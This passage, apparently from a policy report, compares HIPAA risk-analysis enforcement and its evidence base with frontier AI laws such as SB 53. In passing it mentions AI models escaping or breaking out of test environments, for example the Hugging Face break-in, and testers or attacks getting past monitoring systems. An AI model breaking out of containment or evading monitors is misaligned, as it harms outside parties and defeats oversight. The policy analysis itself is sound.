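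That count understates OCR's activity. HHS had counted 12 actions by March 2026, then announced four settlements over poor risk analyses in April but raised the count only to 13. In July, HHS announced that the hospital group OSF Healthcare would pay $552,250 after finding no adequate risk analysis, but counted the case only as its 21st ransomware action. Lehigh Valley's settlement in October included the same finding. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* counts 16 agreements over poor risk analyses between January and August 2025 alone, followed by six months with none.

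Even 16 settlements in eight months is few. At the 2023 rate of 721 large breach reports a year, OCR would have received about 480 in that time, so perhaps one report in 30 leads to such a settlement. This is only a rough guide, because the settlements concern older breaches and OCR closes many other cases after the organisation makes repairs. The median of the six payments in the table is about $282,500, so an organisation that has already had a large breach could expect to pay OCR about $9,400 on average. That is less than the $15,000 a thorough consultant might charge for a good analysis beforehand.

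According to Tech for Senior Living's *Why Is OCR Enforcing HIPAA Again in 2026?* (2026), OCR's director, Paula Stannard, has said that in 2026 the initiative will also cover whether organisations reduced the risks they found. OCR released a video about risk management in April. But the published findings in nine settlements announced from February to October 2026 contain no separate charge of failing to manage risks. Such charges may come later, since most of the breaches happened before 2024. It is also difficult to accuse an organisation of ignoring risks it never identified.

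### Bad analyses that nobody investigates

Most cases begin with a breach, so OCR seldom sees a bad risk analysis at an organisation that has avoided one. Suppose 1,000 clinics do as badly as the covered entities in the 2016-2017 audits, so that about 860 have poor analyses. If 3 per cent of those report a large breach in a year, OCR investigates about 26. The other 834 can carry on as before, and their managers may reasonably conclude that the template was good enough.

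Some organisations also fail to notice breaches, which leaves them with less to report than organisations that look for intruders. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) describes a case against subsidiaries of Perry Johnson, a company that transcribes and codes medical records. Its software recorded a hacker's movements, but staff had allegedly configured it so poorly that it didn't alert the security team. The company reportedly learned of the theft only when the hackers told it, two months later. If the hackers had kept quiet, there might have been no report or investigation.

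AI regulators could avoid much of this problem by examining every frontier developer's assessment each year, without waiting for an accident. They could also investigate near misses, such as a model that escapes a test environment but harms nobody. California's high threshold for incident reports makes such investigations harder, since it left even the break-in at Hugging Face unreported.

### The M.D. Anderson ruling

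OCR can press organisations to settle because it can penalise those that refuse, but a court may overturn the penalty. The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center refused to settle over its lost laptop and USB drives. An administrative law judge upheld the $4.3 million penalty in 2018, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned it on 14 January 2021.

The hospital's paperwork was better than most. Its encryption policies dated from 2006, and its risk analyses had rated the lack of encryption on devices as a high risk. But it did not start introducing encryption across the organisation until 2011, and had not finished when the devices disappeared in 2012 and 2013. By the three tests, its assessment was specific and apparently well founded, but led to too little change for years.

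The court nevertheless found four faults with the penalty. The rule required only "a mechanism" for encryption, which the hospital had. HHS also had not proved that the hospital disclosed patient data. The rule defined disclosure as releasing information to someone outside, and losing a USB drive is not the same as releasing what is on it. HHS had not penalised some other organisations that lost unencrypted devices, and it did not adequately explain why it treated them differently. It had also applied a yearly limit of $1.5 million, when the legal limit was $100,000. By then HHS had conceded that it could not defend a penalty of more than $450,000.

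Even after the ruling, a safeguard on paper may not satisfy the law. OCR had charged the hospital only with breaking the encryption and disclosure rules, so the court didn't decide whether it had met its risk management duty. That duty requires measures "sufficient" to reduce risks to a reasonable level, and encrypting only some devices might well fall short. OCR would probably have had a stronger case if it had relied on the hospital's own finding that the risk was high, which is a good reason to extend OCR's initiative to risk management.

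The same problem could arise if a developer promises in its frontier AI framework to have "a monitoring system" for models in internal use. The developer could keep that promise by monitoring only a tenth of its AI agents. If it promises to monitor every agent and record any exception, an investigator can compare the list of agents with the monitoring logs.

### Credit for recognised security practices

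Nine days before the ruling, the President signed a law that rewards organisations for security work done before an investigation. It requires HHS to consider whether an organisation had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. These include practices that HHS developed with the health care industry and methods based on NIST's standards. If the organisation can show this, HHS may reduce a fine, end an audit early or ask for less in a settlement. The law does not let HHS increase a fine because an organisation lacks such practices.

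The 12-month requirement makes it harder for an organisation to earn credit by buying a security product the week after a breach. In a 2022 request for public comment, HHS added that an organisation must use a practice actively and consistently, not just document that it has adopted it. That is the right standard, but HHS still has to tell active use from well-kept records. The organisation also chooses whether to claim the credit and what evidence to submit.

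A similar rule for AI would need some changes. A developer that had used the same hacking test for 12 months might deserve less credit, because its models could have outgrown the test. It would make more sense to give credit for lasting habits, such as checking that each test environment is isolated or letting an outsider repeat earlier attacks on the monitoring system.

### Penalties in the frontier AI laws

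California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalties under SB 53. A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

This is very little money for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing of 2 November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so every eight minutes the company took in as much as the maximum fine for one violation.

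Comparing the fine with the cost of obeying is more useful. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue could keep a promise in its framework only by delaying a model for a week, and the delay cost it 1 per cent of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. A developer that considered only the fine would break the promise, even if it were certain to be caught. Bad publicity and shareholder lawsuits might change that calculation.

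The total could be higher if a court counted many violations. The penalty section does not specify whether a developer that goes without a safeguard for 100 days has committed one violation or 100, which could mean a penalty of $1 million or $100 million. The legislature could clarify this by adding a sentence.

New York's act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, and 3 per cent of that is about $2 billion. A developer would have to take a fine of that size seriously even if it thought the fine was unlikely.

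### Enforcement as of December 2026

No lawsuit under SB 53 appears to be public as of early December 2026. California's Attorney General has neither confirmed nor denied investigating the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. New York's act has not yet taken effect, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August. The officials who have acted most openly against frontier developers have relied on older laws.

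Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August about the break-in at Hugging Face. None came from California, New York or Illinois, the states with frontier AI laws. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published, they warned that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and privacy statutes. They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of records, including any staff concerns or recommendations about safeguards for testing. Those records could show whether managers knew of a danger and did nothing, which outsiders can't learn from a published framework. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers.

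Their last request was more questionable. They asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. That condition was reasonable after what had happened, but developers use such tests to find out how dangerous a model is. A long halt could leave a developer with a more capable model and no current assessment of its dangers. OpenAI was assessing Astra's hacking abilities that same week.

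The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

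The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. The order had required regular outside assessments, which did not prevent the violations. An FTC order could make breaking a safety promise far more expensive for a developer than SB 53 does. But the FTC would first have to show that the company misled or unfairly harmed people, and a poor risk assessment does not necessarily do either.

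### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City already requires assessments of some algorithms and enforces the requirement mainly through complaints. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose job candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

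Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer initially decides whether its tool does. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, or might have decided that a manager's final say put its tool outside the law.

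In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. When the auditors tested the city's hotline, 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place.

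Frontier developers will find it harder to claim that SB 53 doesn't cover them, because it determines coverage by computing power and revenue instead of a judgement about the tool's role. Watchdog groups also read developers' documents closely. But outsiders rarely know what a developer's unreleased models are doing, just as job applicants rarely know that an algorithm rejected them, so if California waits for complaints, it will mostly hear about released models.

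### Choosing between remedies

A fine is simple, but the danger may remain after the company pays it. Monitored repair addresses the danger more directly, but its main problem in AI is that it is slow. The deadlines in Consociate's agreement add up to 180 days before it has to adopt a risk management plan, not counting HHS's own reviews. A frontier developer could release several models in that time. An order would therefore have to cover how the company assesses models, including future ones, and the regulator would need experts who could judge whether a new assessment was good.

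The four states that settled with Perry Johnson in November 2026 combined the two remedies. Smalley reports that the company pays $300,000 now and another $9.7 million if it doesn't make the required security reforms. If the reforms cost $3 million, making them would be cheaper than paying the rest of the fine. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the settlement greatly raises the penalty for failing to act on a plan. It still depends on someone checking the reforms. California could not threaten a developer with nearly as large a penalty under SB 53 unless it could prove several violations.

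Court orders suit dangers that can't wait. A judge could order a company to stop a dangerous test within days, whereas OCR has to negotiate or impose a penalty afterwards. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. California's unfair competition law lets the Attorney General seek court orders against unlawful business practices and might fill the gap, though it is untested for this purpose. A judge would also need good technical advice, because an order as broad as the halt requested in August could stop the assessments as well as the dangerous activity.

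Whistleblowers can expose a bad assessment before it leads to an accident. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer with other duties who notices that a test environment is connected to the internet may not qualify for the act's special protection. SB 53 also offers no reward. Under the federal False Claims Act, a whistleblower whose case recovers money for the government usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of it. The same share of a $1 million fine would be at most $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk their career.

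The value of credit for good practice also depends on the size of the penalty. Halving a $1 million fine saves a developer with Anthropic's revenue about four minutes' worth of that revenue. Having fewer inspections, or ending them earlier, would probably be worth more to the developer, as long as the regulator had first checked that the practices were in use.

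## Whether assessment duties reduce harm

Fines and inspections are worthwhile only if the assessments they produce make people safer. An organisation has to write an assessment, change its safeguards because of it, and thereby prevent some harm. Each step can happen without the next. For example, a clinic can encrypt every laptop and still have its records exposed through an old server.

The 2016-2017 audits showed that most organisations fell short on both documents and safeguards. The Security Rule's effect on harm is harder to study because the rule took effect almost everywhere at once, so researchers can't compare hospitals that had to analyse their risks with similar hospitals that didn't. Instead, they have compared hospitals that were all under the rule, or studied planning laws in other industries.

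### Security technology and breaches in 5,000 hospitals

Angst and colleagues tested whether security technology prevents breaches only when hospitals build it into their daily work. They followed US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, in a sample that grew from 3,998 to 5,882, and recorded 938 breaches. They also counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital used, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. They call this count "IT security investment", but it doesn't measure spending, and a spyware filter counts as much as an iris scanner.

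No database shows whether a hospital adopted its technology substantively, as part of its core work, or symbolically, for the sake of appearances. Angst and colleagues therefore used a growth mixture model, which searches for hidden groups whose members change over time in different ways. It worked roughly as follows:

1. They assumed that there were two groups of hospitals, each with its own trend in the likelihood of a breach.
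2. The model estimated both trends. It also used each hospital's record of breaches to estimate how likely the hospital was to belong to each group.
3. They then tested whether traits such as size, age and ownership predicted a hospital's group.

Within each group, the model has roughly this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bS* + (*c* + *dS*)*t*

Here *p* is the probability that a hospital has a breach in a given year, so *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of a breach. *S* is the hospital's average number of security technologies, and *t* is the number of years since 2005. The coefficient *b* measures how the odds in 2005 varied with each additional technology, and *d* measures how that relationship changed each year.

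| Group | Odds of a breach in 2005, per additional technology | Yearly change in that relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive adopters | 46% higher (*b* = 0.38) | 2% increase (*d* = 0.02, not statistically significant) |
| Symbolic adopters | 11% lower (*b* = −0.12, not statistically significant) | 6% increase (*d* = 0.06, borderline significant) |

After 2006, the likelihood of a breach stayed roughly flat at substantive adopters and rose steeply at symbolic adopters. Angst and colleagues had expected it to fall over time at substantive adopters with more technology. For hospitals with an average amount of technology, their model predicts almost the same yearly chance of a breach in both groups in 2005, but a chance 14 percentage points higher for symbolic adopters by 2010 and 38 points higher by 2013.

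The study concludes that security investments are effective only at substantive adopters, but its coefficients don't show technology reducing breaches in either group in 2013. Adding eight years of *d* to *b* gives the relationship for that year. Each additional technology was associated with about 70 per cent higher odds of a breach at substantive adopters and about 40 per cent higher odds at symbolic ones, though the figure for symbolic adopters is very uncertain.

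Hospitals with more records to lose may buy more technology, and hospitals with better monitoring may notice more breaches. Angst and colleagues did compare technology and breaches from different years to check whether breaches had prompted hospitals to buy technology, and the results hardly changed.

Emily Block, who co-wrote the study, told the University of Alberta that the trends arise because staff make mistakes while they integrate a new security system, then improve as it becomes routine. She said symbolic adopters avoid this disruption and so have fewer breaches, "but only in the short term". The study gives little support for this early advantage. It recorded only nine breaches in 2005, when the predicted difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and by 2006 symbolic adopters were already doing worse.

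### Who the symbolic adopters were

The study's main weakness is that nobody observed how any hospital used its technology. The model grouped hospitals by their breach records, and Angst and colleagues then identified the group with steeply rising breaches as the symbolic adopters. So the rise isn't independent evidence that symbolic adoption is dangerous.

The hospitals' traits are better evidence, because the model didn't use them to form the groups. Six of the seven predictions about symbolic adopters were right. Symbolic adopters were more likely to be small, old, for-profit and faith-based, to belong to small hospital systems, and to be slow to adopt new technology. Teaching hospitals were also expected to be symbolic adopters, but they were more likely to be substantive adopters.

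Ownership had by far the largest effect. Other things being equal, for-profit status multiplied a hospital's odds of being in the symbolic group by about 80, though the margin of error was wide. This fits the theory that for-profit hospitals spend less on security that brings no quick return, but a few unlucky hospital chains could produce the same pattern.

Chains matter because the study recorded a breach at every hospital in a system when any one of them had a breach, so one incident at a chain of 50 would count as 50. It was done this way because more than 77 per cent of the hospitals used an index that identifies patients across their whole system. But the choice makes a big difference. The study counted 515 breaches for 2005 to 2010, whereas an earlier study by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, which did not count this way, found 234 hospitals with at least one.

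The symbolic group must also be small. Only 2.1 per cent of hospitals had a breach in 2013. If symbolic adopters had at least a 38 per cent chance of a breach each year, and the model matches the overall rate, they made up at most about one hospital in 18. OCR's auditors found poor risk analyses at most of the organisations they examined, so the symbolic group can't simply be the hospitals that did only the paperwork.

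Relias Media's *Which Hospitals Are Most at Risk of Data Breaches?* describes another study, led by Johns Hopkins researchers, which found that teaching hospitals and larger medical centres were most at risk. Angst and colleagues instead associate teaching status and larger size with the safer group. Both studies could be right if large teaching hospitals have more breaches than other hospitals but their breach rate is not rising.

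Every hospital in the Angst study was subject to HIPAA, so the study can't show whether the duty to analyse risks reduced breaches. It gives modest support for having reviewers ask how staff use a safeguard, not only whether the hospital has bought it.

### Attesting to federal standards

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, come closer to testing an assessment requirement. To receive federal incentives for electronic records, hospitals had to attest that they met "meaningful use" standards, which included a security risk analysis. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar hospitals that did not, and compared how breaches changed in each group. If, for example, breaches fell from 5 to 3 per 100 hospitals among those that attested and from 5 to 4 among the others, the estimated effect of attestation would be one fewer breach per 100 hospitals.

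The results depended on the kind of breach. Hospitals that attested to the first stage of the standards had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff increased at first but fell in the long run. Kwon and Johnson found no link with malicious breaches by staff, perhaps because employees who steal records often already have legitimate access to them.

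This is mildly encouraging, but the standards also covered how hospitals used their new record systems, so something other than the risk analysis may explain the result. The early increase in accidents could come from staff learning unfamiliar software. Hospitals also chose when to attest, and matching makes the groups similar only in traits that researchers can measure. A hospital with unusually conscientious managers, for example, might both attest early and have fewer breaches.

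Pressure from partners may also help. Temple University's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* summarises a study by Sunil Wattal and colleagues of more than 3,000 hospitals between 2010 and 2015. Joining a health information exchange, a network for sharing patient records, reduced a hospital's likelihood of a breach by 35 per cent. The reduction was greater in states with security laws for these exchanges. Hospitals that joined also adopted more security applications, so more technology was associated with fewer breaches, unlike in the Angst study.

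Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) reports research suggesting that the security measures hospitals introduce after a breach may delay life-saving care. Requiring doctors to log in twice, for instance, could help protect records from hackers but slow access to test results in an emergency. AI safeguards involve similar trade-offs, since a filter that blocks criminals' requests for help with hacking may also block requests from a hospital's own security staff.

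### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

Pollution law provides better evidence on planning duties, because only some American states imposed them. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to study 14 states that adopted such laws in the 1990s. The laws required plants to plan reductions but let them choose the goals and methods. Plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, changing production so that it creates less pollution.

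In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash estimate that plants subject to these laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than similar facilities did. So the laws seem to have changed both what plants did and how much they released.

Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, studied a broader mix of state programmes, including technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. She followed 7,157 facilities from 1988 to 2003. After allowing for differences between facilities and for changes over time that affected all of them, she found that the programmes accounted for a fall in releases of 11.5 to 12.4 per cent. Without those adjustments, average releases were more than 39 per cent lower after a state adopted a programme than before, so the simple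 before-and-after comparison greatly overstates the programmes' effect.

Technical assistance and educational outreach worked best. Penalties for not reporting were mostly ineffective, except for substances that regulators could easily monitor. Filing fees tended to increase reported releases, which may only mean that facilities reported more fully. Bennear and Bui both relied on the plants' self-reported figures. Also, a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

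Coglianese and Nash reviewed several studies of other attempts to improve companies' environmental management and found mixed results. About 300 metal finishers joined a voluntary programme that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1998, but they had made many of their improvements before it began. In a survey of 3,200 factories, managers whose customers had required them to adopt an environmental management system reported better recycling and fewer spills than managers without one. The two groups did not differ on several other measures.

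Some participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe doubted that management systems caused the improvements. Perhaps committed managers adopt such systems and would have reduced pollution anyway. Likewise, if the company with the best frontier AI framework also has the best safety record, the framework may not be the reason.

### Why the rise in breaches does not show that HIPAA failed

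In Bui's figures, large breaches reported to HHS rose by 87 per cent between 2016 and 2022. The Security Rule's duty to analyse risks was in force at both dates, so something else must have caused at least part of the rise. The trend alone can therefore give a misleading picture of the rule's effect.

Attackers became more active, and ransomware gave them an easy way to make money from hospitals. If attacks tripled while breaches rose by 87 per cent, the share of attacks that succeeded would have fallen by 38 per cent, and hospitals would have been getting better at stopping them. Nobody has a reliable count of failed attacks, so nobody can say whether this happened.

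Reporting also changed in July 2016, when HHS told organisations to presume that ransomware on ePHI was a reportable breach unless they could show a low probability that it had compromised the data. Organisations may also have become better at detecting intruders. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that only one breach in ten becomes known. If that rose to two in ten, reported breaches would double even if the actual number of breaches stayed the same.

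The number of breach reports is a crude measure of harm. Breaches in 2022 affected more than 40 million people, according to Clement (2023). Breaches in 2023 affected about four times as many, though the number of reports rose far less.

These arguments don't show that the Security Rule worked. Without it, breaches might have risen by 200 per cent, or by the same 87 per cent.

### Whether paperwork takes time from safety work

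Even a useful assessment takes time that staff could have spent on safeguards. One participant at the conference estimated that the paperwork for a federal rule on chemical accidents took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. The problem could be worse in AI, because few people can assess a model's hacking abilities, and the same people may be needed to test its safeguards. Writing up tests they have already run would leave them less time to look for flaws.

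The reply is that planning produces information managers would not otherwise have looked for. Companies can overlook even profitable improvements because searching for them takes time, and a planning duty makes them search. The estimated 100,000 hours of paperwork is also a small burden if many facilities share it. Another study that Coglianese and Nash discuss covered more than 15,000 chemical facilities, and divided among that many, the paperwork would take each less than seven hours a year.

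This reply is convincing for the analysis itself but not for all the work around it. Checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet is safety work that a developer should do whether or not a law requires it, while rewriting the result in a different format for each regulator is paperwork. A company could fairly measure the burden within a week by asking its safety staff how many hours they spend on each kind of work.

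### Which HIPAA lessons carry over to AI

Hospitals and frontier developers differ in ways that make some HIPAA lessons more important for AI and others less useful.

| Difference | Health care | Frontier AI | Lesson it strengthens | Lesson it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and skill of firms | Many thousands, often with little security expertise | A few, with world-class experts | Examine each firm's work closely | Give firms clearer instructions and better templates |
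| Past losses | Hundreds of large breaches a year | No catastrophes, but some near misses | Show the evidence behind every rating | Estimate likelihood from past losses |
| Speed of change | Encrypting a laptop remains useful for years | Models improve every few months | Reassess after important changes | Repair problems over two or three years |
| Who bears the harm | Patients, but hospitals also pay | Mostly people with no connection to the developer | Penalise failure to act on a known risk | Expect firms to act out of self-interest |
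| Whether failure is visible | Large breaches usually become public once someone notices them | Near misses may stay inside the company | Give outsiders access to internal records | Wait for an incident before investigating |

The small number of developers makes their assessments easier to inspect, but it will make AI laws harder to evaluate. Bennear could compare thousands of plants in states with and without planning laws. The laws in California, New York and Illinois will cover the same few AI companies, so there will be no similar group without such a duty to compare them with. If none of them has a serious accident next year, that could be due to the laws or to luck.

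Rating risks by likelihood and severity assumes that people can list the risks in advance and that their causes stay fairly stable. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that neither assumption holds for AI systems, because they adapt and interact with people's incentives. That argument and the lack of past catastrophes are good reasons to distrust a precise probability of catastrophe, but weaker reasons to stop listing risks, because some of the dangers of 2026 were ordinary. For example, Anthropic's test environment had an internet connection that nobody had checked, and a careful assessor could have found it.

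The speed of AI progress matters partly because safeguards take time to work. In the Angst study, the likelihood of a breach among substantive adopters took at least a year to level off, and in Kwon and Johnson's study, accidental breaches rose before they fell. METR's measure of how long AI models can work on their own is growing about tenfold a year. A developer that takes a year to learn to use a monitoring system properly will by then be monitoring a far more capable model.

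Hospitals have some financial reasons to prevent breaches. Nearly 600 of them spent millions on ransoms, lawsuits and other costs in 2022, according to Clement. AI developers also lose money when their models misbehave, as OpenAI did when it paused training after the Hugging Face break-in. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer that delays a model to test it further may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

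Planning laws reduced pollution even though it also harms outsiders, which is a reason for some optimism. But factories often save money by cutting waste, while developers rarely save money by delaying a model.

Bui's results are the best statistical support for outside checks, because penalties changed what plants reported only for substances that regulators could monitor easily. Frontier developers' internal models are closer to the substances that are hard to monitor, since outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account of what happened.

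### The evidence on frontier AI frameworks

Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of frontier AI frameworks "uncertain". Most of the frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they carry them out, and there are no standardised outside audits. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. Writing in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Bengio and colleagues also thought it too early to judge in detail how it and other new laws would affect risk management or actual harm.

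Since then, OpenAI's assessments have led it to pause some work on Astra and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody knows whether either decision prevented any harm. The break-ins of 2026 don't prove that frameworks are useless either, because the number of known cases would have risen even if safeguards had improved. The models had become much more capable, and companies searched harder for similar incidents after the first disclosure.

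Catastrophes are too rare to count, so researchers will have to measure things that should affect their likelihood, such as how often testers get past a monitoring system, how quickly staff stop a misbehaving model, or how many test environments fail an isolation check. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes its own risk measures, warns that AI labs would have direct incentives to improve their scores without reducing the underlying risk. For example, a developer could train its monitoring system to catch last year's attacks, so testers would also need attacks the developer hasn't seen.
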